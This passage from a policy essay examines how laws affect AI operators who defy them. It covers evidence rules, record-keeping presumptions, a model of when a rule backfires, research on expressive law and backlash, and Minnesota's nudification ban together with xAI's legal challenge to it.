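- By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Bellin would instead treat AI output as hearsay, under the rule that generally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a chatbot.

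Neither proposal would make defiant operators easier to sue. Rule 707 could make it slightly harder. For example, a victim who wanted to use an AI tool meant to identify which model made a picture would have to show that the tool works. That requirement seems right, since a bad tool could identify the wrong company. Most suits under AB 621 will be in California's state courts, which have their own rules of evidence, so Rule 707 would not apply to them.

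### Records that nobody made

When an operator ignores a duty to keep records, the regulator can easily prove that the records are missing, but often can't prove anything else. Ofcom proved that 4chan had not handed over a risk assessment, but fining the site did not establish how much illegal material British users had seen. If an AI company never tests its chatbot for dangerous answers, a regulator can penalize it for the missing tests without learning what they would have found.

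American judges can draw conclusions from missing evidence, though mostly when someone has destroyed it. Under the federal rules, a judge may tell the jury to assume that lost electronic files were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party had a duty to preserve them and meant to deprive the other side of them. Someone who never kept logs has none to destroy, so cautious operators may prefer to know as little as possible about their own products.

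Legislators can remove that advantage by having courts presume against a party that stays silent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does something like this. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove her injury, and usually that the defect caused it. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an open-weight model would generally not be covered.

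More record-keeping also endangers the people it is meant to protect. A nudification service that stored every image to comply with a logging rule would build an archive of abuse that hackers could steal, and a chatbot's logs can contain a user's medical history or confessions. Regulators could reduce the danger by asking for digital fingerprints of images instead of the images themselves, and by setting a date for deletion. A defiant operator would keep whatever it liked regardless of the rules, so most of the risk they create would fall on honest companies' users.

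## Effects on everyone else

Honest companies spend money on record-keeping and many other duties that defiant operators ignore. Critics can therefore argue not only that lawbreakers ignore a rule but that the rule makes matters worse, because it burdens the operators who obey and leaves the market to those who don't.

### When a rule helps the operators who break it

This stronger objection has five steps:

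1. Complying with a rule costs an operator money or makes its product less attractive.
2. Some operators ignore the rule and avoid that cost.
3. Customers therefore leave the operators who comply for those who don't.
4. The services they move to are more dangerous.
5. So the rule increases the total harm.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open-weight models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that if American developers kept their models closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably still have the best ones, because adversaries are good at stealing them, while universities, start-ups and small businesses would go without. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The R Street Institute has made a similar argument about online age-check laws, which it says are often ineffective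 and may lead to more dangerous behaviour.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on three quantities. Suppose a rule reduces the harm from a compliant service by a fraction r. A share m of its users leave for a defiant service, where each user causes k times as much harm as a user of the compliant service did before the rule. The users who stay now cause (1 − m)(1 − r) of the original harm, and those who leave cause m × k. Together they cause more harm than before if

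m > r / (k − 1 + r)

The table shows what share of users would have to leave before the rule backfired:

| Danger of the defiant service | Rule cuts harm by 10% | Rule cuts harm by 50% | Rule cuts harm by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the compliant one | Cannot backfire | Cannot backfire | Cannot backfire |
| 3 times as dangerous | 4.8% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times as dangerous | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

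The objection is therefore weaker the more harm a rule prevents and the fewer customers it annoys. Counting users can also mislead, because a novelist won't leave a chatbot that refuses to write malware, but a criminal might go to a company like Abliteration. If the few people who leave would have caused most of the harm, m should be their share of the harm rather than their share of users.

American age-check laws provide some evidence on whether customers move to providers that ignore the rules. Louisiana and 17 other states passed such laws for pornography sites from January 2023. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* used Google search data to compare each state with a weighted mix of other states. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for a site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%. CSMaP, a research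 centre at New York University, reports that searches for VPN services also rose.

These percentages describe two sites that may have started with different numbers of searches. If both began with 100, the total would fall from 200 to about 197. If the noncompliant site began with only 60, the total would fall from 160 to 138. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since someone who meets an age check may search for several other sites before giving up. Still, the study suggests that many customers move to sites that ignore the rules.

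The finding probably applies fairly well to nudification services, because they are much alike. It applies less well to the most capable AI models, since few defiant operators could offer an equally good substitute. It also doesn't show that the sites people moved to were more dangerous, which the objection depends on.

Compliance can hurt lawful competitors even if nobody defies the rule. A safety assessment that costs $1 million would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. Legislators can exempt small companies, but a small company can also run a dangerous service.

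### What investors, staff and competitors learn

The five steps leave out people, such as investors, who change their behaviour because they learn what the law requires. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other matters, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). SpaceX also warned investors in its stock market filing that people might use its AI for illegal purposes. An investor who dislikes that risk can demand safeguards or invest elsewhere. An engineer who refuses to remove a filter has a better argument if removing it is illegal, and a school can rule out an unlawful tool without testing it. None of this affects an operator who works alone with his own money.

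Some companies comply with a law before anyone threatens to enforce it. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law has no enforcement provision of its own, and as of that month the attorney general had issued no guidance and started no case (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. xAI had sued the state instead, and in March a judge refused to suspend the law (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). The two companies' compliance is only modest evidence of respect for the law, because complying was a small burden. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's summary as particularly general.

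In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams offers a theory of why people might follow a rule that nobody enforces. He considers situations in which people want to coordinate but disagree about how. For example, two drivers approaching a junction would each prefer to go first, but both would rather give way than crash. A sign that gives one of them priority makes each expect the other to follow it, so both have reason to follow it even if no police officer is watching.

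McAdams and Janice Nadler tested this in 2005 with a laboratory game that had the same structure. A message recommending one outcome made players more likely to choose it, even though there was no penalty for ignoring the message. This happened even when the players knew that a spinner had picked the message at random.

Suppose two companies that run image generators would both like to block undressing requests, but each fears losing customers if it acts alone. A law that takes effect on a fixed date could give each company enough confidence that the other will act. If each would rather keep selling fake nudes whatever its competitor does, that confidence won't change its behavior, and legislators need penalties.

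### Whether laws change norms

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that legislators can also use law to condemn conduct and so change social norms. People often pick up after their dogs or avoid smoking in certain places because they expect others to disapprove, even though the police seldom enforce the rules. Sunstein wanted a law's supporters to show that it would have good effects, not just that it sent a good message.

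Researchers have tested whether legal change by itself affects norms in several ways:

- Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger (2023) ran experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. They described actions just inside or just outside a legal limit, such as driving slightly below or above a speed limit, and measured how acceptable people thought others would find them. Acceptability dropped at the legal limit by more than the small difference in conduct could explain.
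- Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 Americans five times around the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change.
- Patricia Funk (2007) studied Swiss cantons that had fined non-voters a token amount, about one franc. When cantons abolished the duty to vote, turnout fell by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points.

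Together these studies are good evidence that law can affect what people think others approve of, and sometimes what they do. None of them concerns AI. Speeding, marriage and voting are familiar subjects with established norms, whereas many people have never thought about whether it is wrong to make a fake nude and keep it private. A law might therefore influence them more, or they might never hear of it.

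The study closest to AI, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), looked at people who were already sharing fake nudes, and its results are discouraging. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a critical supplier. The study examined 48 weeks of posts on 4chan and two other sites, using other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Deepfake posts and requests rose above the estimate on all three sites and stayed there, although on one site the rise had begun before the House vote.

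Because the vote and the closure came close together, the study can't separate their effects. The closure may have sent users to the other sites while the Act discouraged a few people from posting. AI tools were also improving, which could have increased deepfakes faster than other pornography even if no users had moved from the closed site. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the data end in September 2025, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mostly studied the announcement of a law. They found no sign that the three sites were taking posts down. Their study is strong evidence that the announcement did not deter committed users, but it provides little evidence of how the law would affect a teenager who has never made a deepfake.

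### Backlash

Punishment can also make some people more determined to offend. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, proposed that it does so when four conditions hold:

1. The offender thinks the punishment is unfair.
2. He has weak ties to the people or community punishing him.
3. He sees it as an attack on who he is and not on what he did.
4. He refuses to feel ashamed.

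Sherman drew on experiments in which American police randomly chose whether to arrest domestic violence suspects or respond more mildly. In Milwaukee, arrest seemed to reduce later violence by suspects with jobs but increase it among unemployed suspects, who had less to lose.

Sherman's theory fits 4chan's mockery of Ofcom quite well. But Sherman was writing about people the police had arrested, and a company that only receives letters may react differently. A public joke about a fine also doesn't show that the company is breaking more rules than before.

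In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), Valerie Braithwaite, who surveyed Australian taxpayers, distinguishes resistant people, who object to how an authority uses its power, from dismissive people, who reject the authority itself. Fairer treatment can win back resistant people, but politeness has little effect on dismissive ones. A chatbot company that finds a rule vague may comply once the regulator explains it. Gab, which denies that Ofcom can regulate it, is more like the dismissive taxpayers. A regulator that first offers to meet, as Ofcom did with 4chan, loses little time and can find out which kind of operator it is dealing with.

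After Facebook removed known members of six banned hate organisations, the organisations' audiences viewed and posted less hateful content on average. *Disrupting hate* (2023), by Meta researchers Daniel Robert Thomas and Laila Wahedi, measured this by comparing changes in each audience's behaviour with changes among similar users. The people closest to the organisations showed some signs of backlash at first, but they too became less engaged over time.

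Thomas and Wahedi worked for the company whose policy they were evaluating, and they couldn't see what people did on other platforms. Shiza Ali and colleagues (2021) found that people who moved to Gab after Twitter or Reddit suspended them became more active and more toxic there, but had a smaller potential audience. The two studies are compatible, because a removal can shrink an organisation's audience while making some of those who remain angrier. Neither study shows whether this makes violence more or less likely.

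Private companies made all these removals, and none involved an AI service. A law against an extremist chatbot might provoke more resentment than a company's decision, since followers could call it government censorship. But a chatbot's customers often use it alone and may have no group to defend.

### Rules that people see others break

A legislature that passes rules it can't enforce may teach people to take other laws less seriously. Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg (2008) tested a version of this idea in the Netherlands by putting up a fence with two signs, one forbidding people to lock bicycles to it and another forbidding them to walk through a gap. When the bicycles stood near the fence, 27% of people walked through the gap. When the researchers broke the first rule by locking the bicycles to the fence, 82% did.

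This was a small experiment about a trivial rule, and its subjects saw the violation in front of them. Funk's Swiss voters obeyed a rule with almost no penalty, so weak enforcement doesn't always lead people to disregard a rule. They may have obeyed because most of them saw their neighbours voting. If so, a regulator should worry less about unpaid fines that few people hear of than about a popular service that breaks the rules in public for months.

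Whether people think a law is fair also matters. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2005) had some participants read about laws they were likely to consider unjust. These participants then said they were more willing to break unrelated laws, such as traffic rules. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, but the result suggests that a law drafted badly enough to seem unjust can reduce compliance with other laws.

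### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on nudification technology in spring 2026 by 197 votes to one. Three women had told a House committee that a man they trusted had made fake nudes of them and dozens of others. One had found pornographic images based on a photograph from her private Facebook account. Existing laws mostly punish people who share such images, but legislators wanted to stop services from making them.

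The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify an image or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image of an identifiable person to show an "intimate part" that the original did not show. The definition covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising these services. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so ordinary photo-editing software is probably exempt.

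The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, which is 20 times the ordinary penalty under California's AB 621. One customer who made 20 pictures could therefore expose an operator to $10 million in penalties. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

It is unclear how this law applies to open-weight models. A company that offers one for download might count as giving access to a nudification program. The company could claim the exemption because running the model takes skill, but the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and someone who has installed an image model may only need to type a sentence.

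xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may act against people who spread fake nudes without consent but argued that this law goes much further. Fortune (2026) reports its complaints that the law covers images people make of themselves and has no exception for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

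Several critics who dislike xAI agree with much of this. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual offences code, which includes the buttocks, breast, groin and inner thigh. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator whom Masnick and Moody quote in *Nudification stories*, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. Masnick argued in Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) that the state was letting Elon Musk "act like a First Amendment martyr". He also worried that if a court struck the law down, people would conclude that nudification apps were acceptable.

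The state's lawyers defend the law mainly by saying that it regulates a tool and not speech, much as a ban on selling lock picks would not restrict what people read in a bookshop. They also say that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because its users decide what to create. That is unsettled. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor interviewed on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), said courts still have to work out whether the company, the user or the person who receives the output holds the right to free speech. The state also has an answer to each of the main complaints about the law's scope:

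| Complaint | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| It covers swimwear | The harm is in exposing a body part that the person chose to cover |
| It covers images made with consent | An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one |
| It covers political satire | Obvious fakes are exempt, and people can make others with tools that require skill |
| It punishes companies that try to prevent abuse | xAI can measure the abuse on its service but has failed to stop it |

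The law's coverage of these images is not disputed in the answers on swimwear and consent. The argument there is that people lose little because they can make similar pictures another way. That is a reasonable point about a nude selfie, but a weaker reason to ban a harmless bikini picture that a woman makes of herself. An exception for written consent, like the one in AB 621, would protect her without helping someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague. The state has a stronger case for banning sexual images of children and most realistic nudes of adults who did not consent.

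Minnesota's legislators had a model in the state's earlier law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state Supreme Court upheld that law in *State v. Casillas* (2020), largely because it was narrow. It required intent and a lack of consent, and exempted uses such as journalism. The 2026 law has none of these limits. Legislators may have left out intent because it is hard to prove, but they could have used a presumption like California's instead.

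### The rulings in xAI's case

Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July to block the law temporarily and on 4 September to suspend it during the lawsuit. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He wrote that the company would have moved faster if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Masnick replied that three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional case. But opponents of a Minnesota law on prediction markets, due to take effect the same day, had filed three lawsuits by early June.

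Frank also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, but he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional questions "complex", and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Readers therefore could not infer much about the law's validity from headlines about xAI's defeat.

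xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds, so it also says little about the final outcome. Its reach may be narrower than the headlines suggest. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal injunctions are generally supposed to protect only the party that asked for them. xAI also sued only the attorney general, so victims may still be able to bring their own cases.

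### Suing and disobeying

xAI changed Grok in Minnesota while it was fighting the law. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users there, and that its moderation of their image-editing requests had risen by more than 10%. These are xAI's own statements, and it had a reason to emphasise how much the law was costing it. But if they are accurate, the law affected a large operator within weeks, without a fine and before any court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. A company that simply ignored the law would have left the feature on.

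The lawsuit also led xAI to disclose, in its complaint, that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. Ofcom, by contrast, could not get 4chan to hand over its risk assessment. If xAI wins, legislators in other states will learn which limits a ban needs. If it loses, other companies will have less reason to bring the same challenge.

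A court can suspend a law for months before deciding whether it is valid, leaving victims without its protection in the meantime. Legislators can reduce that risk by drafting narrowly. Minnesota's wide definition gave xAI arguments it would not have had against a ban on realistic nudes made without consent, and those arguments may have helped it win the October order. The law may also have led Minnesotans to lose access to harmless edits from Grok in August, while anonymous nudification sites had little reason to change anything.

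A company can also sue just to delay a rule that it expects the courts to uphold. But if xAI loses and then switches the feature back on in Minnesota, a judge can reach its American assets.
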